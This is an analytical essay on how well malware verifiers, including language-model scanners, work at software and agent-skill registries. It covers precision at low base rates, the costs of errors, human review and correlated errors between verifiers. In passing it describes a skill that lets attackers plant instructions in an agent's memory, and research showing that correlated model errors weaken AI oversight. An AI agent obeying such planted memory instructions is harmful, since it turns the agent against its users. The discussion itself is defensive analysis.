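ClawHub publishes results from several scanners, but the dataset that Koc and colleagues released had no human labels to check them against. Xiong and Zhang added some human labels in *After the Party* (2026), a Monash University study that compared three scanners on the registry: one based on a language model, one that uses static analysis, and VirusTotal.

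On 22 June 2026, ClawHub listed 65,175 skills, and 61,990 of them had a usable result from all three scanners. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446, and the language model alone flagged 15,874. Very few flags labelled a skill malicious. The language model gave that label to one skill and rated 22,862 suspicious.

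Scanners that look for different things can disagree without any of them being wrong, so Xiong and Zhang needed people to judge the skills. They used only skills whose archived files all matched the listed version exactly. Because the archive ended in March, this left 276 skills, 122 with at least one flag and 154 with none. They drew 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills from these, making sure to include rare combinations of flags.

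Two annotators, one with seven years of experience and the other with five, independently labelled all 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed to flag 69 skills. A flag meant that the skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, for example about privacy or money. Access to something sensitive was not enough if the skill explained it and had suitable safeguards. A skill could therefore be flagged even if it was not intended to cause harm.

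| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Wrongly flagged, among skills that needed no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | 67.40% | 61.06% | 18.72% |
| **Static analysis** | 74.84% | 21.67% | 4.62% |
| **VirusTotal** | 50.74% | 25.11% | 15.46% |

Xiong and Zhang weighted each sampled skill by the number of skills it represented in the pool of 276. The rates therefore apply to that pool and not to ClawHub as a whole, where newer skills may differ from those unchanged since March. The rates are also imprecise. For example, the language model's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%.

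The broad definition affects the scanners differently. VirusTotal's antivirus engines look for malware, so VirusTotal's sensitivity of 25.11% doesn't mean it missed three quarters of the malware. The language model's usual label, "suspicious", is much closer to what the annotators were asked to decide, which probably helped its score.

Based on the published rates, an estimated 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag, and the language model caught about 65 of them. Counting flags from the other two scanners as well raises this to about 70 but adds about 20 wrong flags. The remaining 37 or so had no flag from any scanner. They make up 24.16% of the skills that all three passed, so a skill with no flags still had roughly a one in four chance of being one that a person would want reviewed.

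### Why the results range from perfect to poor

The choice of harmless samples accounts for some of the spread in results. Ryan and colleagues started with 9,127 harmless packages and kept the 3,700 shortest that had at least 20 lines. The longest of these had 260 lines, while the average in the original collection was 134,148. This was reasonable because the malicious packages were also short and the models could take in only so much text. But a registry has to examine large packages too, and the models became somewhat worse at naming indicators as packages grew longer.

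Popular software also seems easier to judge than obscure software. In the test by Wyss and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly flagged one of the 1,000 popular updates and seven of the 1,000 random ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged 19 popular updates and 56 random ones. A company that tests a verifier on well-known packages could therefore underestimate how often the verifier will reject the work of little-known authors.

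Malicious samples can also make a test too easy, particularly when researchers reuse old collections. The packages in the study by Ryan and colleagues were public, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have been in the models' training data. The same could be true of the past npm attacks, some of which were widely reported. A model that recognises an attack from its training data may still miss one that nobody has described yet. Wyss and colleagues standardised variable names before giving the code to the models, which makes memorised samples harder to recognise but may not prevent it. Newer files avoid this problem. Project Ire's sensitivity was much lower on newer files than on public drivers, although the newer files were also harder in other ways.

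Reference labels can inflate a model's measured accuracy when they depend on that model's own verdicts. The labelled skills in SkillVetBench come from a companion paper by largely the same group, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026). In the two-stage process it describes, a language model first reads the skill. If the model and a marketplace scanner both flag the skill, it goes to a sandbox, where harmful behaviour can confirm that it is malicious. A test set that took all its malicious skills from such a process would guarantee the language model a perfect detection rate, because any skill the model missed would never reach the sandbox. A perfect score is informative only if somebody identified the malicious skills without relying on the model being tested.

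The same problem arises when researchers take another scanner's output as the correct answer. ClawHub's dataset, for example, records the verdicts of ClawHub's own judge. A new verifier that agreed with every verdict would score 100% while repeating all the judge's mistakes. Bad labels can also make a verifier look worse than it is. Truong-Le and colleagues drew two thirds of their harmless skills from a curated public list and did not check them for malware. If a few were malicious, some of the false rejects were correct detections, though this is unlikely to explain 40 flags on 60 skills.

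The studies also define "malicious" differently. Wyss and colleagues looked for malware that somebody had deliberately put into updates. Hossain and colleagues used categories that also cover mistakes. For example, one skill stores text from users in an agent's memory without checking it, so an attacker could plant instructions there. That is a dangerous flaw, but the skill's author may have meant no harm. A scanner that found every piece of malware and nothing else would do well in the first test and badly against the annotators at Monash, so scores from the two studies can't be ranked against each other.

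Accuracy also varies between models, but size is a poor guide to it. In SkillVetBench, Mixtral-8x7B ranked last, just below a much smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B averaged an F1 of 0.69 across all prompts and settings, slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B with 0.67. GPT-5.4's results on oversight suggest that the prompt can matter as much as the model. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and evidence, and an operator who changes any of these needs to measure accuracy again.

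Running the old tests on today's models would help show how much verifiers have improved, but the results would be hard to interpret. Several of these test sets are now public, along with their labels, so a newer model is more likely to have been trained on them.

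## What a verdict means when malicious software is rare

Most test collections contain a much higher share of malware than a registry receives. About 9% of the samples that Wyss and colleagues used were malicious, as were 57% of the skills that Truong-Le and colleagues used. The share on npm may be around 1%, or much lower. A verifier's sensitivity and false reject rate may carry over from a test to a registry if the software is similar, but its precision will be lower because malware is rarer there.

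### From error rates to precision

Write b for the base rate, S for sensitivity and F for the false reject rate. Malicious software that the verifier flags makes up bS of all submissions, and harmless software that it flags makes up (1 − b)F. Precision P is the malicious share of these flags:

P = bS / (bS + (1 − b)F)

This is an application of Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to use in terms of odds, as in the estimate for Project Ire's test files:

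P/(1 − P) = b/(1 − b) × S/F

A flag multiplies the odds that a package is malicious by S/F, where S is the share of malicious packages the model flags and F is the share of safe packages it flags. If S is 90% and F is 1%, the odds become 90 times higher, so the flag is strong evidence. But if only one package in 10,000 is malicious, a flagged package still has less than a 1% chance of being malicious.

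*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to programs that watch computers for break-ins. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. This surprises many people, who tend to ignore the base rate when they estimate such probabilities, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

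Axelsson then imagined a computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every break-in could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records. At the same false alarm rate but a sensitivity of only 70%, 58% of the alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system. This follows from the odds formula, in which raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% improves the odds by a ninth, whereas cutting the false reject rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies them by ten.

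### A day at npm's scale

GitHub reports that more than 30,000 packages are published to npm each day, hundreds of them malicious. This rough calculation assumes 30,000 packages, 300 of them malicious, and a verifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false reject rate of 1%. The two rates are invented, not measurements of npm's scanner. The verifier catches 270 malicious packages, admits the other 30 and wrongly rejects 297 of the 29,700 harmless ones. The other rows in the table change one assumption at a time.

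| Malicious packages a day | False reject rate | Malware caught | Malware admitted | Harmless packages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1% | 270 | 30 | 297 | 48% |
| **300** | 0.1% | 270 | 30 | 30 | 90% |
| **3** | 1% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.9% |

The verifier is equally skilled in the first and last rows, but a flag is right about half the time in one and almost always wrong in the other. It is hard to know which row is closer to reality. Earlier in 2026, there were around 46 malicious npm packages a day, according to data from the security company Sonatype cited by OpenSourceMalware. With 46 instead of 300, precision at the 1% rate would be about 12%.

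The number also varies greatly from day to day. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in May an attacker used a stolen maintainer account to publish 639 malicious versions of @antv packages in one hour. A campaign in 2025 put more than 150,000 malicious packages on npm in a couple of days. Most flags could be correct during such an attack and wrong the following week, even if the verifier stays the same.

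Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when malware is rare. In the first row, the verifier judges 98.9% of the packages correctly, but a gate that admitted everything would be right for 99%. A "safe" verdict is also less impressive than it sounds. In the first row, about one in 980 of the packages that pass is malicious, compared with one in 100 before the check. In the last row, the figure is one in 99,000, mainly because there was so little malware before the check.

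### When rejecting is worth the cost

Whether a precision of 48% is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a particular package is malicious, given everything the gate knows about it. Let R be the cost of rejecting harmless software and A the cost of admitting malicious software. Rejecting the package has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, and admitting it has an expected cost of pA. Rejection is cheaper when pA is greater than (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

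p > R/(R + A)

If admitting malware and rejecting a safe package are equally harmful, the gate should reject packages that are more likely than not to be malicious. If admitting malware is 99 times as harmful, the gate should reject any package with more than a 1% chance of being malicious.

The rule applies to each package's own probability of being malicious, while precision is an average over all flagged packages, and some flags will be much more doubtful than others. To use the rule, an operator has to convert the verifier's scores into probabilities by checking how often packages with a given score prove malicious.

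The harm from a wrong verdict is hard to estimate. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* describes how npm wrongly marked stylus, a popular package, as malicious in July 2025. Software builds that depended on it failed for about 12 hours, and stylus's maintainers turned to social media to get attention. The outage also gave attackers a chance to offer malicious "workarounds", though Checkmarx had no confirmed reports of anyone being targeted. An account associated with stylus had published an unrelated malicious package, and the ban on that account caused the outage. Although this was not a scanner's error, a scanner that rejected a package like stylus could do similar damage. For a new package with no users, R would be little more than its author's lost time.

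A gate can also hold a package for a person to review. If a review costs C and always gives the right answer, it is cheaper than admitting the package when p is above C/A, and cheaper than rejecting it when p is below 1 − C/R. With C = 1, R = 20 and A = 500, the gate should admit packages when p is below 0.2%, reject them when p is above 95% and hold the rest. The range for holding packages is very wide, and with real reviewers C rises as the queue grows. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma for break-in alarms, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times.

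### The same detector at a registry and a company

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues tested this trade-off on real submissions in *One Detector Fits All*. Their detector is a trained classifier, not a language model, so the operator can choose a false reject rate by setting its threshold.

On a standard collection with about as many malicious packages as harmless ones, the detector caught 96% of the malware at a false reject rate of 1%, which implies a precision of about 99%. On 122,398 releases collected from PyPI in late 2024, at the same false reject rate, precision was 17%. Most of the drop came from the lower base rate of malware. Sensitivity also fell, to 69%, but if it had stayed at 96%, precision would still have been only about 22%.

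The researchers then retrained the detector and tested it on about 92,000 PyPI releases from 37 days in spring 2025. Using public databases and their own checks, they identified 216 as malicious, about one in 425. The true number may be higher because this count omits malware that nobody reported and the detectors missed.

| Chosen false reject rate | Malware caught (of 216) | Harmless releases flagged | Precision |
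|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| **1%** | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| **10%** | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |

Moving from 0.1% to 1% catches 88 more malicious releases and flags 700 more harmless ones, about eight for each extra detection. This is worthwhile if admitting a malicious release does more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a harmless one. Moving from 1% to 10% catches only 16 more malicious releases and flags 8,371 more harmless ones, about 523 for each extra detection.

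For PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues chose a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which misses more than half of the malware. They chose it because PyPI's maintainers had said in earlier interviews that they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alerts. PyPI had also tried malware scanning in 2020 and given up two years later because there were too many false alarms. The researchers calculate that at one minute per alert, the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. This underestimates the work, because reviewers would also have to check the correct alerts, which brings the total to about 33 minutes. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the total would be nearly 30 hours.

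A trial for a large multinational company used the 10% setting. The company used 584 Python packages, which had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. The detector flagged 46 of these releases (2.9%), a little over one a day, and all 46 were harmless. That rate is well below the nominal 10%, perhaps because established packages look less like malware. Nobody attacked any of the company's packages during the trial, so it could not measure sensitivity. The detector caught 91% of malware at this setting on PyPI as a whole, but it might do worse on an attack hidden in an update to a well-known package.

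The company could reject releases on weaker evidence because it had few to check, and a mistaken rejection often means only that developers keep the previous version a little longer. A registry's mistaken rejection affects the author and everyone waiting for the release. But malware that a registry accepts can also reach many more victims, so comparing the harm from the two errors doesn't by itself show that registries should be more lenient. Reviewers' limited time is at least as important.

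### npm's gate

npm was scanning packages before it had a gate. In April 2026 GitHub stated that it scanned every package version for malware and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. It gave the false reject problem as the reason, noting that a rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publications a day. This agrees with the 297 in the worked example.

On 28 July GitHub announced that npm would scan new packages before anyone could install them. After the scan, npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The delay is typically about five minutes but can reach 15 minutes or more at busy times or for large packages, and GitHub guarantees neither figure. During the wait, publishers cannot withdraw the version or mark it as deprecated. If npm blocks a package, its publisher "may" receive a notification with an option to appeal, and npm may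 also act against the publisher's account. GitHub did not say in the announcement whether the scanner uses an AI model, but the rarity of malware affects what a verdict means either way.

OpenSourceMalware called the gate "the correct architecture", because malware that never becomes installable harms nobody. It complained that GitHub had not named the detection engine or published a catch rate, a false reject rate or a time limit for appeals. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell which row of the earlier table describes npm. OpenSourceMalware also assumed that npm had moved its existing scanner to an earlier point. That is plausible, but GitHub had not said so, and an improved scanner would have made OpenSourceMalware's list of past failures less relevant.

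They also argued that the human review described in April contradicts the five-minute delay promised in July. Nobody could review hundreds of detections a day that fast, they said, so the decision to block must now be automatic. But they overlooked the option to hold a package. Five minutes is the typical delay for all publications, most of which the scanner presumably clears, and a held package could wait much longer for a reviewer. The critics may still be right about packages that npm blocks outright, because GitHub hasn't said whether a person confirms those decisions first.

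OpenSourceMalware predicted that the gate would stop obvious malware, including exact copies of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. About six weeks later, Woollacott reports, the security company Aikido found four packages on npm that carried a Shai-Hulud payload with the same hash as the one used in May. The packages had passed the new scan. One incident can't establish a miss rate, and nobody outside GitHub knows how many similar packages the gate stopped. But this was an easy case, since comparing hashes requires no judgement about what the code does.

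### Legitimate software that resembles malware

False rejects affect some software authors more than others. A verifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless packages overall might flag nearly every release of a particular penetration-testing tool. Human specialists can disagree with automated warnings about such software. In the slides *RubyGems on the watch*, Mensfeld, a member of the security team at RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, insists that metasploit-payloads "is NOT malicious". The package supplies code for a well-known penetration-testing tool, and the statement appears to be a response to a warning from Google's Chrome browser.

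npm's answer is to ask for more evidence. The declaration that its dual-use policy requires consists of a label in the package's metadata and a text file called DISCLOSURE. The label can trigger additional scanning suited to such software, and staff may read the file when they review the package. Declaring a package doesn't guarantee that npm will publish it. npm says the declaration is necessary because packages often install and run automatically, as dependencies of other packages, without anyone reading them first. For security research posted in ordinary code repositories, GitHub only recommends a disclaimer.

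Maintainers must also prove their identity with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, when they release dual-use software. GitHub's announcement allows trusted publishing, in which an automated build service proves its identity without a stored password, but npm's policy also requires a person to then approve the release with a second factor. This approval makes the release safer if an attacker has taken over the build service.

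OpenSourceMalware objected that no attacker will ever file a disclosure, so only honest authors will do the paperwork. This is probably true of most attackers, but the policy's stated aim is to keep npm from blocking legitimate tools, and it can achieve that without catching anyone. If only honest authors declared their software, a declaration would be good evidence that a package was harmless. That would change as soon as attackers began filing declarations too, which is a good reason not to admit declared packages automatically. Npm's policy also lets authors withdraw a declaration after a review by its staff, although the critics said they never could.

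Some packages are harder to classify. Researchers sometimes publish packages to show that a company's computers would download a public package in place of an internal one with the same name. npm's policy doesn't specify whether these demonstrations count as dual-use software. Montaruli and colleagues included 13 proof-of-concept packages in their 92 correct detections. Some of the 13 sent basic information about the user's machine to suspicious addresses. If all 13 were counted as false rejects instead, precision at the strictest setting in the table would fall from 53% to 46%.

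### The people who review the flags

When people review a verifier's flags, their mistakes become part of the gate's error rates. In the first npm example, they would review 567 flagged packages a day. At ten minutes each, this would take about 95 hours, or twelve people working every day of the week. Suppose they released 5% of the flagged malware and rejected 5% of the flagged harmless packages. False rejects would fall from 297 to about 15, and precision would rise from 48% to about 95%. But false accepts would rise from 30 to about 44, because the reviewers would release some malware that the verifier had caught.

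Human review can work with very low precision if there are few flags, as it does at RubyGems.org. Haught reports in *How RubyGems.org Protects Our Community’s Critical OSS Infrastructure* that about 95% of flagged packages prove legitimate. A security engineer checks the code of each flagged package and asks a colleague when in doubt. The registry removes only about one malicious or spam package a week, which suggests that the team reviews no more than about 20 flags a week. At the same precision, a scanner that caught 270 malicious npm packages a day would produce 5,400 flags a day.

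Even a small registry can take days to act. On July 20, 2025, the RubyGems.org team confirmed that a group of packages was stealing passwords, and it removed nearly all of them between July 23 and 28. A gate that held flagged packages until someone reviewed them would have protected users during those days. It would also have delayed harmless packages, which make up most of those flagged. Volunteers do a significant part of this work, so the registry can't simply require more of it.

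Frequent false alarms can also make people careless. Axelsson argued that they would teach a security officer to ignore every alarm, even when there was time to investigate them all. No experiments had tested this for alarms about computer break-ins, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. The effect isn't inevitable, since the team at RubyGems.org still investigates flags that are wrong 95% of the time. However, reviewing code is their task rather than an interruption to other work. Haught also doesn't report how much malware the reviewers release by mistake, so fatigue could still be affecting their decisions.

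Reviewers may also trust the verifier too much, particularly if it is usually right. In the npm example with 90% precision, a reviewer who confirmed every flag without reading any code would be right nine times out of ten, and all 30 harmless packages would stay blocked. The reviewers at RubyGems.org evidently don't defer to their scanner, since they overturn most of its flags. But its many false alarms give them reason to doubt it, and reviewers with a more precise verifier might behave differently. Reviewers can guard against this by judging a package before they see the verdict, as the annotators in the Monash study of ClawHub did. This takes longer, because they can't start from the code the verifier flagged.

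## How errors combine across verifiers and accumulate over many decisions

Human reviewers are scarce, so an operator who wants a second opinion on a package may use a second verifier instead. The benefit depends on how the gate combines the two verdicts and how often both verifiers misjudge the same package.

### Two verifiers at one gate

Suppose that two verifiers each miss 10% of malware and that a flag from either one blocks a package, so malware gets in only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 1% of malware (10% of 10%) will get in. If they always miss the same packages, 10% will get in, and the second verifier adds no protection.

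Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Write p for the miss rate of each verifier and r for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of malware that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the joint miss rate if the verifiers' errors are independent. The second adds a fraction r of the gap between that rate and p, the highest possible joint miss rate. With p = 10% and r = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.3 × 9%, or 3.7%. The second verifier then misses 37% of the packages the first one missed, instead of the 10% expected under independence.

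The same formula gives the share of harmless software that both verifiers flag. The table uses the npm example again, with 300 malicious and 29,700 harmless packages a day. Each verifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false reject rate of 1%, and r is the same for both kinds of error.

| The gate blocks a package if | r | Malware admitted (of 300) | Harmless packages flagged (of 29,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
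| **The only verifier flags it** | – | 30 | 297 |
| **Either of two flags it** | 0 | 3 | 591 |
| **Either of two flags it** | 0.3 | 11 | 503 |
| **Both flag it** | 0 | 57 | 3 |
| **Both flag it** | 0.3 | 49 | 91 |

When a flag from either verifier is enough to stop a package and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, the second verifier stops 19 more malicious packages and flags 206 more harmless ones, about 11 for each extra detection. With independent errors, it stops 27 more and flags 294 more, about the same ratio. Correlation of this kind therefore reduces extra detections and extra false alarms by the same proportion.

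The last two rows resemble the two-stage systems at Datadog and Helsing. With independent errors, sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Correlation reduces misses here, because verifiers that miss the same packages also catch the same ones. But it greatly increases the number of harmless packages that both flag, and the second stage is usually added to clear those.

A false reject rate of 1% is optimistic for some scanners now in use. Truong-Le and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner and YARA, a tool that searches files for known patterns, on 60 harmless and 80 malicious skills. Each caught 73 of the malicious skills, but Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 33 of the harmless ones and YARA wrongly flagged 49. Blocking every skill that either tool flagged would have caught at most seven more malicious skills than using one tool alone, and it would have rejected at least 49 of the harmless ones.

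### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers faced the question of independence long before AI verifiers existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority result. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

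Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that each decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

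Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 cases, a figure that follows from the published test statistic. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

Many of the shared failures came from similar mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for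 everybody, and that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves the shared misunderstandings.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not hold for other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that it fails. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

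It is also hard to show that errors are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Gates have a milder form of this problem. In a test on 100 malicious packages, the two verifiers in the first example would both miss about one package if their errors were independent and about four if r were 0.3. Counts this small can easily differ by three by chance.

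### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may well make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in published model answers to multiple-choice questions. One of their datasets covered 71 models and more than 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Accurate models shared more of their wrong answers than weak ones did, even if they came from different companies.

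In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, one that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared the mistakes of models from different developers. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. If this trend has continued, a verifier built on a newer model may miss less malware, but adding a second such verifier will remove a smaller share of the remaining misses.

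The measure Kim and colleagues used doesn't carry over directly to a gate, because two verifiers that can only answer "malicious" or "harmless" always agree when both are wrong about a package. The important quantity is how often they are wrong about the same package, which r describes.

Kohli (2026) measured this correlation directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.39 across three datasets, and was 0.44 in another task, where the models chose the better of two responses. These results suggest that the value of 0.3 in the npm example is a little too low.

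Kohli converted the correlations into an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is their average correlation. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6. The effective number describes how well a panel's votes average out, so it is not the number of independent verifiers at a gate that blocks software when any verifier flags it. The more relevant result for such a gate is that all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

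Kohli estimated question difficulty from the disagreement among the 100 people and found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Using verifiers from different companies may help less than expected. In Kohli's main test, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, found a bigger difference. Across its panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Adding a new family to that panel helped much more than adding a new prompt.

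Results also differ on whether a panel beats its best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* did, but Kohli's at best matched its strongest model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A gate can block software when only one verifier flags it, whereas a majority vote would let it through. Blocking on a single flag would catch more malware, but any verifier's false alarm would also block safe software.

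*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested whether five models could tell which segments of computer logs contained an attack. In one set of tests, every model found all five attacks, but GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 145 harmless segments and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 116. Flagging a segment whenever either of these two models did would have produced at least 116 false alarms and no extra detections.

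None of these experiments measured correlated misses on malicious packages, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ for code review. Each model also got about a third of Kohli's questions wrong, so r could be higher or lower for verifiers that rarely err. An operator can measure the correlation for its own verifiers only by running them on the same labelled malware and counting the packages they all miss.

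### Scanners that flag different skills

Registries publish plenty of data on how often scanners agree, but agreement rates don't measure how often scanners make the same mistake. Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners that supply evidence to ClawHub's judge. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills in their dataset. All three flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one.

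The overlap is small partly because two of the scanners flag few skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of them, VirusTotal 7.8% and ClawHub's static analysis 6.6%. If each had picked that many skills at random, all three would have flagged about 167 of the same skills. The actual number, 468, is nearly three times that. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners, so each pair agreed only slightly more often than chance.

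Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, made a similar comparison of five scanners, using skills from Skills.sh, a marketplace that lists skills stored on GitHub. Three of the scanners were the marketplace's own, one was Cisco's, and one was an analysis that the researchers built on GPT-5.3. All five had examined 27,111 of the skills.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
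|---|---|
| **None** | 18,709 |
| **One** | 6,032 |
| **Two** | 1,629 |
| **Three** | 540 |
| **Four** | 168 |
| **All five** | 33 |

The scanners could disagree this much because they check for different problems, so their disagreement doesn't establish that their errors are independent. VirusTotal looks for malware, whereas SkillSpector often warns about excessive permissions. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub's judge labeled suspicious but only 6.8% of those it labeled malicious.

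Such specialisation can make a pair of scanners better than the formula for independent errors predicts. Suppose half of all malicious skills hide the harm in a script and the other half in the written instructions. One scanner catches 90% of the first group and none of the second, while the other does the reverse. Each misses 55% of malicious skills overall. Two independent scanners with that miss rate would both miss about 30%, but this pair misses only 10%, because each catches most of what the other misses, which makes the correlation r negative.

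However, the second scanner provides no backup within either group. If the first scanner misses a harmful script, nothing else checks it, even though two scanners have passed the skill. All three of ClawHub's scanners could also miss harm that appears only when an agent uses a skill because, as Koc and colleagues point out, none of them fully observes what the agent does then.

To learn whether scanners miss the same skills, researchers need labels that don't come from the scanners. The human labels from Monash University suggest that this happens on ClawHub. Given the three scanners' sensitivities, if their errors were independent, all three would have missed about 24 of the 107 skills that deserved a flag. They missed an estimated 37. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the labels covered more than malware, but it agrees with the studies of language models.

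False alarms can also coincide. Holzbauer and colleagues re-examined 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had rated high risk. When a language model compared each skill with part of the code and documentation from its GitHub project, only 15 still looked suspicious. If that is right, nearly all of these shared warnings were false. However, an attacker can build a project that looks respectable, and people inspected only 18 of the projects, all of which they considered harmless. Both scanners had rated the skills without the project context, which may be why they made the same mistake.

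### What ten thousand admissions add up to

Even a small chance of error per package becomes considerable over many packages. Suppose one submission in 10,000 is malicious and the gate misses 20% of malware. The chance that a given submission is malicious and gets in is 1/10,000 × 20%, or one in 50,000. If the packages are independent, the chance of at least one malicious package among n admissions is very nearly

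1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ

For 10,000 admissions this is 18%, and for 50,000 it is 63%. The multinational company in the trial by Montaruli and colleagues used 1,596 new releases in 37 days, so it would reach 10,000 in less than eight months. Its real risk could be much lower, because established packages are probably less often malicious than the average upload to a registry.

When the risk is small, it is roughly proportional to the base rate, the miss rate and the number of admissions, so halving any of them roughly halves it. Adding a second verifier with the same miss rate would reduce the risk from 18% to about 4% if the two verifiers' errors were independent, and to about 8% if r were 0.3. Using fewer packages also reduces the risk, and doesn't require knowing r.

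Malicious packages also tend to arrive in batches, as when an attacker published 639 malicious versions in an hour. If malware always came in sets of ten near-copies, and the verifier either caught or missed a whole set, the average number of malicious admissions would stay the same, but the chance of having any among 10,000 would fall from 18% to about 2%. Each miss would let in all ten copies, so the average is a poor guide to how bad the worst week could be.

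Flags on harmless software add up in the same way, and much faster. On Skills.sh, at least one of the marketplace's scanners flagged 19% of skills. Many projects contain several skills, and 46% of projects had at least one flagged skill. The figure was 61% among projects with a skill installed more than 1,000 times, so a company that refused every project with a flag would lose most of the popular ones. If every project had about seven skills and flags were spread at random, nearly 80% of projects would have one. The actual figure of 46% is lower because projects vary in size and probably also because flags cluster in certain projects.

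The calculation so far assumes that each package gets one chance, but an attacker whose package fails can change it and submit it again. If the gate missed 10% of malicious submissions and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once 65% of the time. Attempts that closely resemble each other will usually get the same verdict, which lowers that probability, but an attacker who learns from each rejection can raise it. The miss rate per submission therefore overstates the protection against a persistent attacker, unless the gate also counts failed attempts against the publisher or limits the number of attempts.

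Honest authors also submit repeatedly. If each release had an independent 1% chance of being falsely rejected, an author who published 50 releases would have a 39% chance of at least one false rejection.

### One verifier behind many gates

When many companies rely on the same verifier, its errors can affect all of them at once. Suppose 100 companies receive the same malicious package, and each uses a verifier that misses 10% of malware. If the verifiers are independent, the package gets into ten companies on average, and almost certainly into at least one. If all 100 companies rely on one verdict from a shared verifier, the average is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that the package gets into none of them and a 10% chance that it gets into all of them.

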